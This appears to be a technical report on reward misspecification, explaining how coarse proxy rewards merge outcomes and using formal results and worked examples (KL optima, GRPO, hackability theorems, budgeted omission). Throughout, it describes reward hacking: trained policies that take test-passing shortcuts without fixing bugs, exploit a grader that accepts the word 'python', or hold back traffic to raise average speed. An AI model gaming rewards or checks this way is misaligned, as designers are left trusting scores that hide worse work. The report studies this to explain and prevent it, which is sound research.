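# Rewards defined over coarse features: what happens when a reward merges outcomes its designer meant to keep apart

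## Rewards, features and merged outcomes

Reinforcement learning trains a system by having it attempt a task many times, giving each attempt a numerical score called the reward, and making the system more likely to repeat what scored well. The system's rule for choosing what to do is its policy, which usually assigns a probability to each option. A robot's policy gives the probability of each movement in each situation, and a language model's policy gives the probability of each possible answer to a prompt. An output is everything the policy produces in one attempt, such as an answer together with its reasoning, a computer program, or every movement of a car over a journey.

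Designers seldom score the whole output. They usually base the reward on features, which are simpler quantities or labels computed from the output, such as whether the final answer matches a key or how fast the traffic moved on average. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018) give a classroom example in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* A teacher wants students to learn the material but cannot observe learning, and so marks a test and some homework. A student can raise the test mark by studying or by cheating, and the homework mark by studying or by looking up the answers online. The student's conduct is the output, the two marks are the features, and the grade the teacher computes from them is the reward. Two students with the same marks get the same grade, even if only one has learned the material.

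A trained system can be in either student's position. The problem has no single name in the literature, and researchers discuss it under reward misspecification, proxy rewards (rewards that a designer uses in place of the intended one) and reward hacking, where a system raises its score through behaviour the designer did not want. This report uses the phrase "coarse reward", which is not an established term.

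### Cells

Write y for an output and f(y) for its features. A reward that depends on the output only through those features has the form r(f(y)). All the outputs with the same value of f make up a cell, and every output in a cell earns the same reward. (Where different features can produce the same score, as when a teacher adds two marks, the total itself counts as the feature.) Write u(y) for the intended reward, the score the designer would give after seeing the whole output. The reward is coarse, and the merging matters, when some cell contains two outputs y and y′ with

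f(y) = f(y′) but u(y) ≠ u(y′).

Merging outputs is a problem only when the designer would have scored them differently. A mathematics checker ought to merge "1/2" and "0.5", for example, but checkers often fail to. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of automatic graders for language models, cites an audit in which four configurations of standard checking software accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of answers that were mathematically identical to the key.

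Designers arrive at such cells in several ways:

- They drop an attribute. If only test results count, a readable program and an unreadable one get the same score.
- They add attributes together. A test mark of 40 and a homework mark of 80 give the same total as 80 and 40.
- They cut a scale at a threshold. With a pass mark of 50, papers worth 51 and 95 both pass.
- They pool people or contexts. An answer that half the raters love and half detest can average the same as one that everybody finds passable.

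One reward may merge outcomes in several of these ways at once. A coding reward given only when a program passes every test ignores whatever the tests do not cover, and it also treats a program that passes nine out of ten tests the same as one that passes none.

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, sort faulty rewards by a different principle. In misweighting, the proxy contains the right attributes in the wrong proportions. In an ontological error, it measures the same concept by another quantity, and in a scope error, it measures over too narrow a domain. Their example of a scope error is a city that monitors speeds only on highways and so pushes congestion onto local streets. In terms of cells, the city has dropped an attribute, so a jammed side street and an empty one get the same score.

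### Noisy rewards and wrongly learned goals

A noisy reward, unlike a coarse one, errs at random. Suppose a grader flips its verdict with probability p, whatever the answer. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, show that an output with true score r receives p + (1 − 2p)r on average. With p = 0.2, a right answer averages 0.8 and a wrong one 0.2, and the right answer scores higher on average for any p below one half. They also trained Qwen3 8B, an open language model, to write short Python programs while inverting the test results for randomly chosen groups of attempts. Training without noise reached a mean score of 0.890 on held-out problems. The score stayed within one percentage point of that at the noise rates they tried up to 20%, was about two points lower at 30%, and dropped substantially from 40%. They had few runs per setting, so these estimates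 are uncertain. At 20% noise, the interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

Other published results are mostly consistent with this. Gupta and Joshi conclude that random errors mainly slow learning, though they lower final accuracy when the training budget is fixed. One model, Llama-3.1-8B, collapsed once 30% of the questions had flipped rewards.

Repetition averages out random errors, but a coarse reward gives the same features the same score every time, so a policy can learn to produce those features. Gupta and Joshi's survey describes an arithmetic experiment by Egashira and colleagues in which the grader wrongly accepted any answer containing the word "python", merging those answers with the correct ones. After training, 0.6% of the model's answers were correct, compared with 85.6% with a clean grader. When a trigger of this kind worked only half the time, the model did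 not exploit it. Gupta and Joshi explain that what counts as a wrong acceptance depends on the intended reward. If the designer wants valid reasoning, accepting a correct final answer reached through flawed steps is a grading error.

An agent can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* separates goal misspecification, where developers give a model an imperfect proxy, from goal misgeneralisation, where a model draws an incorrect general lesson from its training data. To illustrate the latter, it describes an agent trained to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) reports the same effect with a simulated mouse and a piece of cheese in a corner. The mouse was never rewarded in training for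 reaching the corner itself, but some policies still went there when the cheese was elsewhere. This ambiguity can remain even when the labels are perfect. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) considers an agent that learns to judge whether code is correct from labels that are always right. Predicting the truth and predicting what the human engineer would say both fit that training perfectly.

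The training levels in the coin game merged two goals, much as a coarse reward merges two outputs. But the two cases are easy to tell apart by applying the training reward to the unwanted behaviour. An agent that runs past the coin earns nothing, but a student who copies the homework gets full marks, so more training under the same reward would not correct the copying.

### The choice inside a cell

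A coarse reward causes errors both within and between cells, the groups of outputs that share the same feature values. All outputs in a cell earn the same reward, so the reward doesn't favour the better ones, and something else determines which of them the policy produces. A bad output in a high-scoring cell also earns more than a good output in a lower-scoring one, so training moves the policy towards the bad output.

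In language models the habits of the earlier model have a large say in what happens inside a cell. Reinforcement learning usually starts from a model that can already write, the reference model, and many training recipes charge the new policy for moving away from it. Practitioners call this charge the KL penalty, after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. For a given prompt, training then looks for the probabilities p(y) that maximise

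Σ p(y) r(y) − β Σ p(y) log( p(y) / p_ref(y) ), subject to Σ p(y) = 1,

where p_ref is the reference model and β sets the price of departing from it. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) contains a short derivation of the solution. Attach a multiplier λ to the constraint, differentiate with respect to the probability of one output, and set the result to zero:

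r(y) − β( log( p(y) / p_ref(y) ) + 1 ) + λ = 0.

Solving for the logarithm gives log p(y) = log p_ref(y) + r(y)/β + c, with a constant c that is the same for all outputs. Exponentiating gives

p(y) = p_ref(y) · exp( r(y)/β ) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read this as an ordinary Bayesian update, with the reference model as the prior and the exponentiated reward as the evidence. The solution is unique. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, proves that any other distribution falls short of the maximum by exactly β times its divergence from this one.

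Now take two outputs y and y′ from the same cell. Their rewards are equal, so the exponential factors and Z cancel:

p(y) / p(y′) = p_ref(y) / p_ref(y′).

At the optimum, then, training moves probability between cells but leaves the proportions within each cell unchanged, even with a smaller β. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that such equal rewards, combined with weak penalties, are a common reason trained models lose variety, because a good answer that was rare before training stays rare relative to the common ones.

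In an example with invented numbers, a model tries to repair a bug. The reference model produces a careful fix 10% of the time, a shortcut that passes the tests without fixing the bug 30% of the time, and a failed attempt 60% of the time. The careful fix and the shortcut both pass the tests and get a reward of 1, while a failed attempt gets 0. β is 0.5, so exp(1/0.5) is about 7.39.

| Output | Reference model | Reward | p_ref · exp(r/β) | Optimum |
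|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful fix | 10% | 1 | 0.739 | 21% |
| Shortcut | 30% | 1 | 2.217 | 62% |
| Failure | 60% | 0 | 0.600 | 17% |

The share of attempts that pass rises from 40% to 83%, and anyone watching the test results will conclude that training worked. But the careful fix and the shortcut have both roughly doubled in frequency, and the shortcut is still three times as common. As β shrinks towards zero, the failures disappear and the split approaches 25% careful fixes and 75% shortcuts. This limit is the reference model with the failing outputs removed, which Dymetman calls the filtered model. To make the two fixes equally likely at β = 0.5, a designer who could tell them apart would have to score the careful one about 0.55 higher (β times the natural logarithm of 3).

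These are properties of the ideal optimum, and real training can depart from them. For example, *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* describes policies that end up producing only a few of the equally good outcomes.

Ease of discovery also matters, because a policy can only learn from what it samples. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used training method, draws several attempts, or rollouts, for the same prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each rollout's reward, and divides by the standard deviation. In the example, a group of eight rollouts might contain one careful fix, two shortcuts and five failures. The average reward is then 0.375, and each of the three passing rollouts receives the same adjusted score of about 1.3, whichever kind of fix it contains. If all eight pass, every adjusted score is zero and the group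 provides no learning signal, however many shortcuts it contains. At the reference model's frequencies, about 94% of groups of eight contain at least one shortcut and 57% contain at least one careful fix. If the careful fix had a starting frequency of 1%, only 8% of groups would contain one.

Some recent recipes leave out the KL penalty, so the result depends more on which answers happen to be sampled. Dymetman shows that a right-or-wrong reward then gives the same score to every policy that always passes. A policy that repeats one passing answer scores as well as one that keeps the reference model's full variety.

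Any further term in the reward can break the tie, and a very small one may be enough. Suppose the designer adds a bonus of 0.1 for brevity and the shortcut is the shorter fix. At β = 0.5, the shortcut goes from 3 times as likely as the careful fix to about 3.7 times as likely. At β = 0.05, it becomes about 22 times as likely. GX-Chen and colleagues state the general rule that linear differences in reward become exponential differences in probability, and note that at a β of 0.001 practically only one solution is left. The two fixes are now in separate cells, but only because they differ in length, which the designer may hardly care about. In the noise experiments of Plesner and colleagues, a minor term outlasted the main one. At a noise rate of 50%, the test results carried no information on average, but the noise did not affect the penalty of 0.25 for leaving out a properly marked code block,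 so the penalty still provided a signal.

Competition for limited resources can also settle the choice, and Kleinberg and Raghavan's classroom model shows exactly how. Suppose an hour of studying adds 2 units of credit to the test and 2 to the homework, while an hour of cheating adds 3 to the test alone and an hour of copying adds 3 to the homework alone. Cheating is then the fastest way to raise just the test mark, and copying is the fastest way to raise just the homework mark. But matching the effect of one hour of study on both marks takes 40 minutes of cheating and 40 minutes of copying. Studying therefore takes less time when both marks matter, and a teacher who balances their weights suitably can get students to do nothing else.

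If the yield of cheating and copying rises to 5, the same pair of marks takes only 48 minutes of misconduct, which leaves the student 12 minutes to push the marks higher. A student who maximises the grade will then not study at all, and this holds for every grading rule under which better marks never lower the grade. The designer's choice of weights matters only as long as the wanted behaviour takes no more effort than the unwanted behaviour to produce the same features.

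### Errors across cells

Training does harm when the outcomes in a high-scoring cell are bad enough. In the bug example, suppose the designer values a careful fix at 1 and a failure at 0. If a shortcut is worth 0.2, perhaps because it keeps a service running for a while, training raises the average intended reward from 0.16 to 0.33. If a shortcut is worth −1 because it silently deletes records, training lowers the average from −0.20 to −0.42. The training run is identical in both cases, with the proxy rising from 0.40 to 0.83.

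The shortcut's break-even value is −1/3. The optimum keeps one careful fix for every three shortcuts inside the passing cell, so the reward is harmful if that mixture is worth less on average than a failure. The same reward can therefore be safe with one reference model and harmful with another that takes shortcuts more often.

Pan and colleagues produced this kind of error in simulated traffic. Policies rewarded for average speed learned to hold cars back from joining a highway, so the cars already on it went faster but the average commute got longer.

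Adjusting the reward will not always help. Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan (2026), in *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems*, adapt the classroom model to language models. The reward stands for what a prompt can express, and computing effort at answer time replaces the student's hours. In one application, generating a list of academic references, suppose the designer wants a list divided equally between two narrow topics but can only ask for two broader themes. Each topic counts fully towards a different theme and not at all towards the other, while an unwanted third topic counts 0.6 towards both. The equal list scores 0.5 on each theme, and a list entirely on the third topic scores 0.6 on each. Every reward that rises with the two themes therefore ranks the unwanted list higher, so none can elicit the list the designer wants, even though the model could write it.

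The designer can work around this problem by asking one copy of the model for the first topic and another for the second, then joining the results. This works because a reward for a single topic gives that topic 1 and the third topic 0.6. It also shows that the harm from a merge depends on which alternatives the policy can reach. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) builds that dependence into a formal test for when merging is safe.

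## A cleaning robot: when merging outcomes is safe

Skalse and colleagues illustrate their test with a household robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. It can clean any combination of rooms, so it has eight policies, and its reward is the sum of the values of the rooms it cleans. Suppose the owner values a clean attic at 1, a clean bedroom at 1.5 and a clean kitchen at 2, but gives the robot a reward of 1 for each room. This proxy merges all combinations with the same number of rooms, because they get the same reward. The last column of the table shows what changes if the owner values the kitchen at 3.

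| Rooms cleaned | Proxy: 1 per room | Intended reward, kitchen worth 2 | Intended reward, kitchen worth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Attic | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bedroom | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Kitchen | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Attic and bedroom | 2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Attic and kitchen | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Bedroom and kitchen | 2 | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| All three | 3 | 4.5 | 5.5 |

If a clean kitchen is worth 2 to the owner, the merging is harmless. The best single room is worth less than the worst pair, so cleaning more rooms always increases the value to the owner. If the kitchen is worth 3, a robot that switches from the kitchen to the attic and bedroom doubles its reward, while the value of its work falls from 3 to 2.5. The break-even value for the kitchen is 2.5, the combined value of the attic and bedroom.

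Leaving a room out of the reward is also safe in some cases and unsafe in others. Suppose each of the three rooms is worth 1. If the owner rewards only the attic and bedroom, the reward never ranks a less valuable set of clean rooms above a more valuable one. If the owner rewards only the attic, cleaning it alone earns 1, while cleaning the other two rooms earns nothing despite being worth 2. Skalse and colleagues suggest that leaving out details is fine as long as the omitted details together matter less than any single detail that remains.

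That rule of thumb is not quite right. Suppose the attic is worth 1, the bedroom 1.1 and the kitchen 0.5, and the proxy gives the correct values for the attic and bedroom but nothing for the kitchen. The proxy then scores the bedroom alone at 1.1 and the attic and kitchen together at 1, although the owner values that pair at 1.5. A proxy that keeps the correct values for some rooms and drops the rest is safe exactly when the dropped rooms together are worth no more than the smallest gap between two different proxy scores. Here that gap is 0.1, and the kitchen is worth 0.5. For proxies in general, Skalse and colleagues found no simple rule, and a designer has to compare the sets of rooms pair by pair.

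Cleaning the whole house earns the top score under all of these proxies. The reversals matter when training stops before the robot learns to do this, or when the robot doesn't have time to clean everything, a case discussed in the next section.

### Hackable proxies and simplifications

Write U(π) for the average intended reward of a policy π, and R(π) for its average proxy reward. The two rewards are hackable on a given set of policies if the set contains some π and π′ with

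R(π′) > R(π) but U(π′) < U(π).

If no such pair exists, the rewards are unhackable. The definition allows ties, so a proxy may give two policies the same score when the designer prefers one of them, or different scores when the designer is indifferent.

A simplification is a narrower case. The proxy simplifies the intended reward if three conditions hold:

- Whenever U(π) < U(π′), R(π) ≤ R(π′).
- Whenever U(π) = U(π′), R(π) = R(π′).
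- At least one pair has R(π) = R(π′) but U(π) ≠ U(π′).

A simplification can therefore only turn strict preferences into ties. Rewarding the robot equally for each room is a simplification when the kitchen is worth 2. When every room is worth 1, rewarding it only for the attic and bedroom is unhackable but not a simplification. Cleaning the attic and bedroom is worth 2, as is cleaning the attic and kitchen, but the robot earns 2 for the first pair and 1 for the second.

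A reward that gives every policy the same score meets the first two conditions automatically. Skalse and colleagues call it trivial, since it provides no signal for training. They call two rewards equivalent if they rank all policies in the same order, ties included. They ask whether anything useful lies between these extremes.

### Why randomness undoes the merge

With the kitchen still worth 2, the merge is safe if the robot picks its rooms outright but hackable if it can randomise. A robot that cleans only the attic on 90% of days and both the attic and the bedroom on the other 10% averages 1.1 rooms a day and a value of 1.15. A robot that always cleans the kitchen averages 1 room a day and a value of 2. The proxy ranks the first robot higher, even though its average value is lower.

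The same trick shows that any merge makes a non-trivial proxy hackable. Suppose policies A and B have the same proxy score and the designer prefers B. Because the proxy is non-trivial, some policy C scores either higher or lower than they do. If C scores higher, a policy that nearly always follows A and occasionally follows C has a proxy score just above B's, but its intended reward stays close to A's and so below B's. If C scores lower, mixing a little of it into B gives a policy that has a lower proxy score than A but is still better under the intended reward. The same argument with the two rewards swapped shows that an unhackable proxy cannot separate policies that tie under a non-trivial intended reward. When neither reward is trivial, an unhackable proxy must therefore have the same ties as the intended reward and no reversals, which makes the two equivalent.

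This is the content of Theorem 1 in the paper, which covers any set of policies that contains an open set, meaning a small region in which every action probability can vary independently. On such a set, any two non-trivial, unhackable rewards are equivalent. (The paper's abstract says that one of the two must be constant, but the theorem also allows this equivalent case.)

Extending the argument to tasks with many steps takes more work. An agent in a hallway that chooses between left and right afresh at each step will wander about, which differs from picking one direction at the start and keeping to it. Skalse and colleagues therefore describe each policy by its visit counts. For a state s and action a, the visit count is

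F(s, a) = Σ γ^t · P(the agent is in state s and takes action a at time t),

where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives later steps less weight. If u(s, a) is the intended reward for one step, then

U(π) = Σ u(s, a) F(s, a),

and R(π) has the same form with the proxy's step rewards. Both are linear in the visit counts, and the proof rests on that fact. Treat each policy as a point whose coordinates are its visit counts. Policies with equal intended reward lie on a flat surface, and so do policies with equal proxy reward. If the two surfaces through a point differ, they divide the space around it into four wedges, and in one of these the proxy is higher and the intended reward lower. An open set always has policies in that wedge. To avoid a reversal the surfaces must coincide and the two rewards must increase in the same direction. Linearity then carries the agreement from the small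 region to the whole policy set.

The theorem still applies if a designer considers only good policies because training is unlikely to end at a bad one. The policies that score within any fixed distance of the best contain an open set, so the theorem covers them. It also covers the policies that take one action with at least 99% probability in every state, for the same reason.

Dividing a scale into bands fails for the same reason. Skalse and colleagues describe an agent on a line where the intended reward follows a bell curve and the proxy is a step function. To put numbers on their example, suppose the bell curve peaks at 1, and the proxy is 1 within two standard deviations of the peak and 0 beyond. If the agent stays 1.5 standard deviations from the peak, it receives an intended reward of 0.32 and a proxy reward of 1. If it moves one standard deviation toward or away from the peak with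 equal probability, its average intended reward rises to 0.46 (the mean of 0.88 and 0.04), while its average proxy reward falls to 0.5.

The step function never reverses a comparison between two definite positions, but it can reverse one between gambles because it ignores how far each position lies from the boundary. For example, a school with a pass mark of 50 might be choosing between two teaching methods, one that brings every student to 51 and another that brings half to 95 and leaves half at 49. The first method has the higher pass rate, 100% against 50%, but the lower average mark, 51 against 72.

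### What survives with a finite set of policies

Merging becomes possible again if the agent has only a finite set of policies, such as all those that never randomise. By Theorem 2, every intended reward then has a non-trivial proxy that is unhackable but not equivalent to it. We can find one by gradually changing the intended reward into its negative. Along the way, every preference between two policies must pass through a tie before it reverses. If we stop at the first new tie, we get a proxy that merges at least two policies the intended reward ranked differently, without reversing any preference.

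*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (Bhamidipaty, Whitammer and colleagues, 2026) identifies a small gap in this theorem. If there are only two policies and the designer prefers one, a proxy can agree (equivalent), disagree (hackable) or give both the same score (trivial). There is no fourth possibility. The same happens whenever all the visit counts lie on a single line, so the theorem needs to exclude that case. The correction does not affect Theorem 1, which Bhamidipaty and colleagues also prove in a different way.

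Even with a finite list, a designer cannot merge any pair at will. Skalse and colleagues examine a world with two states, 0 and 1, in which the agent chooses a number at each step and moves to the state with that number. It starts in either state with equal probability, and γ is 0.5. Write "01" for the policy that chooses 0 in state 0 and 1 in state 1, and name the other three in the same way. Working out the visit counts gives a relation that holds for every possible reward:

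U(00) + U(11) = 1.5 · U(01) + 0.5 · U(10).

Because of this constraint, only 12 of the 24 strict orderings of the four policies are possible. Suppose the intended values are 0 for policy 00, 1 for 01, 4 for 11 and 5 for 10. A proxy can merge the bottom two, for example with values of 1, 1, 3 and 5, or the top two, with values of 0, 1, 3 and 3. It cannot merge the middle two without merging all four. If 01 and 11 both had the value v, the constraint would make U(00) halfway between v and U(10). But to respect the intended order, U(00) can be no higher than v and U(10) no lower, so all four values would have to be equal.

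Theorem 3 gives a test for whether a non-trivial simplification exists. It takes the number of independent directions in which the policies' visit counts differ and subtracts the number of independent directions along which the intended reward already has ties. A non-trivial simplification exists exactly when the result is at least two. One of the remaining directions only scales the whole reward, which creates no new ties unless the reward is scaled to zero and all policies tie. A second direction makes it possible to adjust the reward until two policies it ranked differently tie, without making all of them tie.

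In the two-state world the visit counts differ in two directions, so an intended reward without ties can be simplified. One merge leaves only one direction, which is too few for a second merge. The paper's definition uses the number of independent visit-count vectors instead of the number of independent differences between them. That number is three here, which would wrongly imply that a second merge is possible. In general, the test fails when the intended reward treats many different kinds of behaviour as equal, because the proxy must preserve all those ties.

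Merging one pair of outcomes can also force other merges. If the robot's owner decides that the attic does not matter once the other two rooms are clean, a reward that adds up room values must assign the attic a value of zero, so the robot gets no reward for cleaning the attic even when the other rooms are dirty.

### Hackable does not mean hacked

Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is "arguably too strict". A proxy counts as hackable if it reverses the intended reward's ranking of even one pair of policies, however small the loss. The definition is also symmetric, so it counts policies that score badly on the proxy but well on the intended reward. Training on the proxy will seldom find complicated policies of this kind. In their example, a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way. Simple ones are more worrying, because training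 may pass through them early, leading the designer to trust the system, and then move on to a worse policy.

A hackable proxy may also do no harm in practice. Skalse and colleagues note that Pan and colleagues saw reward hacking in five of the nine settings they tried. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) distinguishes the largest gap between proxy and intended reward in a class of policies from the gap that a particular training run reaches. The second gap depends on the run's search procedure and budget.

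The theorems do not fit language models exactly, either. Theorems 2 and 3 do not apply because a language model can follow infinitely many policies. Because the model has far fewer adjustable parameters than there are possible texts, it also lacks the freedom Theorem 1 requires, which is to vary every probability independently. Skalse and colleagues show that a safe merge is possible for some infinite policy sets without this freedom, but not for all of them.

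Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, call the unhackability requirement "clearly too restrictive" and propose a different test based on a starting policy. They count a reward as a reasonable proxy if it correlates with the intended reward on the states and actions the starting policy visits. Hacking occurs if optimising the proxy produces less intended reward than the starting policy did.

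The bug-fixing model from the previous section shows the difference. If a careful fix is worth 1, a failure 0 and a shortcut −0.2, the reference model's attempts are worth 0.04 on average. Its passing attempts average 0.1 and its failures 0, so passing the tests correlates with the intended reward. Training to the optimum at β = 0.5 raises the average over all attempts to 0.08. A policy that produces only shortcuts has a perfect proxy score but is worth −0.2, so the reward is hackable by the definition of Skalse and colleagues, whichever policy training finds. Laidlaw and colleagues instead ask whether the optimised policy is worse than the starting one, and here it is not.

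### Reward errors that speed up training

The starting policy matters even more in Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*. They study policy gradient methods, the family that includes GRPO, which adjust a policy step by step in the direction that raises its average reward. In their simplest model, the policy gives each output a score called a logit and converts the logits into probabilities. During training, each logit changes at the rate

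p(y) · (r(y) − average reward).

An output that is already common therefore gains faster than a rare one with a similar reward. In one simulation, the best of five outputs has an intended reward of 1 and a starting probability of 5%. A mediocre output has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 50%. The other three have a reward of −1 and share the remaining 45%, so the average reward is 0. The best output's logit rises at a rate of 0.05 × 1 = 0.05, and the mediocre one's rises eight times as fast, at 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. The policy concentrates on the mediocre output and stalls there, because the average approaches 0.8 and the best output has become too rare to have much influence.

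If a faulty proxy instead scores the mediocre output at −1, merging it with the bad ones, the average reward falls to −0.9. The best output's logit then rises at a rate of 0.095, while the mediocre one's falls at a rate of 0.05, and the policy moves to the best output without stalling. Shang and colleagues found that the benefit grew as they lowered the best output's starting probability from 15% to 5%. They saw the same pattern when they estimated the updates from samples.

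Their main theorem shows that as the best output's starting probability p shrinks, training time on the intended reward grows at least as fast as p^(−14/13), while training time on the faulty proxy grows no faster than 1/p. The difference between the two has no upper limit, but their guaranteed ratio grows slowly. Apart from constants, making the best output a thousand times rarer increases the ratio by a factor of only about 1.7. The proof assumes a single prompt, exact updates and outputs that share no features. If the best and mediocre outputs resemble each other, learning one helps with learning the other, and rewarding the mediocre output may even be necessary.

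Shang and colleagues classify other errors as benign. An output that scores below the policy's average usually loses probability anyway, so its exact score makes little difference. Errors on outputs that the starting policy almost never produces also have little effect, though the theorem behind this requires the starting probability to be exponentially small in the training time. A rare shortcut that is harmless in a short training run may therefore matter in a longer one.

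The paper uses these ideas to improve the standard accuracy test for reward models, which are networks that predict human preferences. The standard test penalises every misranking, while the new one ignores a misranking if the worse answer still scores below the policy's average. The paper's experiments trained four small language models against 13 reward models, with another reward model standing in for the intended reward. The new measure usually predicted the gains from training better than the standard one, but its correlation with them stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

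In a second experiment, Shang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, to follow two instructions at once, such as starting the answer with a verb. One reward gave 0.5 for each instruction followed, and a coarser one gave 1 for following both and 0 otherwise. When one instruction was much easier at the start, the model trained with partial credit could end up learning only that one. With the all-or-nothing reward, it learned both in about half of the runs and neither in the rest. When the two were about equally easy, both rewards tended to work. With some other pairs, partial credit succeeded where the all-or-nothing reward failed.

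Shang and colleagues assume that the only goal is to follow both instructions, so they treat partial credit as an error in the reward. If the designer places some value on a half-correct answer, the all-or-nothing reward is the coarse one, and it still sometimes trains a better model. Designers also choose coarse rewards on purpose for factual questions, as a later section describes.

These findings are consistent with Theorem 1, because the faulty proxy in the simulation is hackable. A policy that gives the best output 10% of the time and bad ones otherwise has a higher proxy score than one that always gives the mediocre output (−0.8 against −1), but a much lower intended reward (−0.8 against 0.8). Under the update rule above, the first training step also raises the average proxy reward while slightly lowering the average intended reward, because the mediocre output loses probability to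 the bad ones as well as to the best. Stopping there would leave the designer with a worse policy than at the start, although further training would lead to the best output.

Theorem 1 shows that a reversal exists somewhere among the policies, whereas Shang and colleagues study how long training takes to reach the best output along one path from one starting point. They point out that a proxy can speed up training even if it changes the order of policies, and can slow training down even if it preserves that order.

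## A limited budget: leaving attributes out versus adding them up

The cleaning robot in the previous section could earn the top score under every proxy by cleaning the whole house. Suppose it has only two hours, and that the attic and bedroom take an hour each while the kitchen takes two. It must choose between the kitchen, worth 3 to the owner, and the other two rooms, worth 2.5 together. A reward of 1 per room leads it to clean the attic and bedroom, and so does a reward that leaves out the kitchen. More training will not help, because the robot already earns the most it can in two hours under either reward.

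One of these rewards adds up the rooms with the wrong weights, and the other drops a room. The two mistakes have the same result here, but their results often differ when a system can divide its resources more finely.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) models this kind of scarcity. The state of the world has L attributes, each of which the designer wants to be higher. The intended reward U and a cost function C are both continuous and rise with every attribute. Only states with C(s) ≤ 0 are possible, so beyond some point one attribute can grow only if another shrinks. Each attribute i has a lower bound b_i. The designer supplies a proxy that rises with some of the attributes and leaves out the rest. The system then changes the world gradually, within the cost limit, until the proxy approaches its highest possible value.

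### Omitted attributes fall to their minimum

The paper's first theorem is that if this process settles at some state, every omitted attribute is at its lower bound there. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, lowering it slightly would free some of the budget without changing the proxy score. That budget could then go toward a small increase in a rewarded attribute. The new state would be possible and have a higher proxy score, so the original state would not be the proxy's maximum, and the process would not have settled there.

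In the KL-penalty model of the first section, outputs in the same cell received the same reward, so their relative probabilities stayed as they were in the reference model. Under a shared budget, two states with the same proxy score are no longer equivalent, because the one with less of the omitted attribute leaves more of the budget for the rewarded ones.

The theorem does not establish that the final state is bad. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the danger with an online content recommender that has four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The intended reward is the sum of the four attributes, and the sum of their squares can be at most 100. The designers reward only advertising revenue and engagement quality.

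For example, suppose the proxy is the sum of those two attributes, which start at 3 each, while the other two start at 6 each, and none can fall below 0. The four attributes initially total 18. As the system moves resources towards the rewarded pair, the total can rise to its maximum of 20, with all four attributes at 5. But the proxy keeps rising beyond that point and peaks when the rewarded attributes are at 7.07 each and the other two are at 0. The total is then 14.1, lower than at the start.

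### When the loss has no limit

The second theorem concerns losses of unlimited size. Its condition is that, for every level u, the states that respect the cost limit and are worth at least u form a compact set. Here "compact" means that the set includes its boundary and does not stretch to infinity. Loosely, if the system moves the world far enough in any direction, the resulting state either exceeds the cost limit or is worth less than u. The condition ignores the attributes' lower bounds.

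Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this condition holds exactly when omitting an attribute can lower the intended reward arbitrarily far. More precisely, for every proxy of this kind, every omitted attribute and every value u, optimising the proxy eventually brings the intended reward down to u or less if the attribute's lower bound is low enough.

The proof that compactness leads to such losses extends the first proof. Compactness guarantees that some state has the highest proxy score among those worth at least u. From that state, the system can lower the omitted attribute and use the freed budget to raise a rewarded one, provided the lower bound is low enough to allow it. The resulting proxy score is higher than that of any state worth at least u, so a system that approaches the proxy's maximum must end up in a state worth less than u.

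The philosopher Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, argues that compactness is both too weak and too strong to explain when proxies fail. His main example has two attributes, x and y, which might stand for happiness and beauty. Neither can fall below 0, and the cost limit is

2^x + 2^y ≤ 20.

The intended reward is x + y, and the proxy is x alone. The proxy's maximum is at about (4.25, 0), where the intended reward is 4.25. A system that starts at (3, 3) therefore lowers the intended reward from 6 to 4.25, but one that starts at (2, 2) raises it from 4 to 4.25. Compactness holds in both cases, so it does not determine whether optimizing the proxy is harmful or beneficial. The lower bound on y limits the damage, and the theorem guarantees large losses only if that bound is low enough.

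Compactness is too strong because it rules out every intended reward with a floor. If no state can be worth less than some value, set u to that value. Every state within the budget is then worth at least u, and the set of these states is unbounded, because attributes can fall without limit once the lower bounds are ignored. Neth passes x + y through an S-shaped function that keeps the result between 0 and 1. This leaves the ranking of states unchanged, and a system that starts at (3, 3) still makes things worse, but compactness no longer holds. The objection shows that the theorem misses many ordinary failures, but it does not undermine the theorem, since a reward with a floor cannot fall without limit.

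Neth proposes two other conditions:

- **Minimal Balance:** in every possible state where the intended reward is at its maximum, at least one omitted attribute is above its lower bound.
- **Actual Balance:** some omitted attribute is above its lower bound in the starting state, and every possible state with that attribute at its bound is worse than the starting state.

Combined with the first theorem, Minimal Balance implies that optimising the proxy does not lead to the best state. Actual Balance implies that it leads to a state worse than the starting one. In Neth's example, Actual Balance holds at (3, 3), because no state with y = 0 is worth more than 4.25, and fails at (2, 2). Actual Balance also requires less of the intended reward, since it depends only on how the reward ranks states, not on the size of the differences between them.

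Omission is harmless when the best state contains none of the omitted attribute. Neth gives a case with the limit 2^(x+3) + 2^y ≤ 20 and an intended reward of x + 2y, where x uses so much of the limit that the best state has x = 0. Rewarding y alone then leads to the best state, even though compactness holds.

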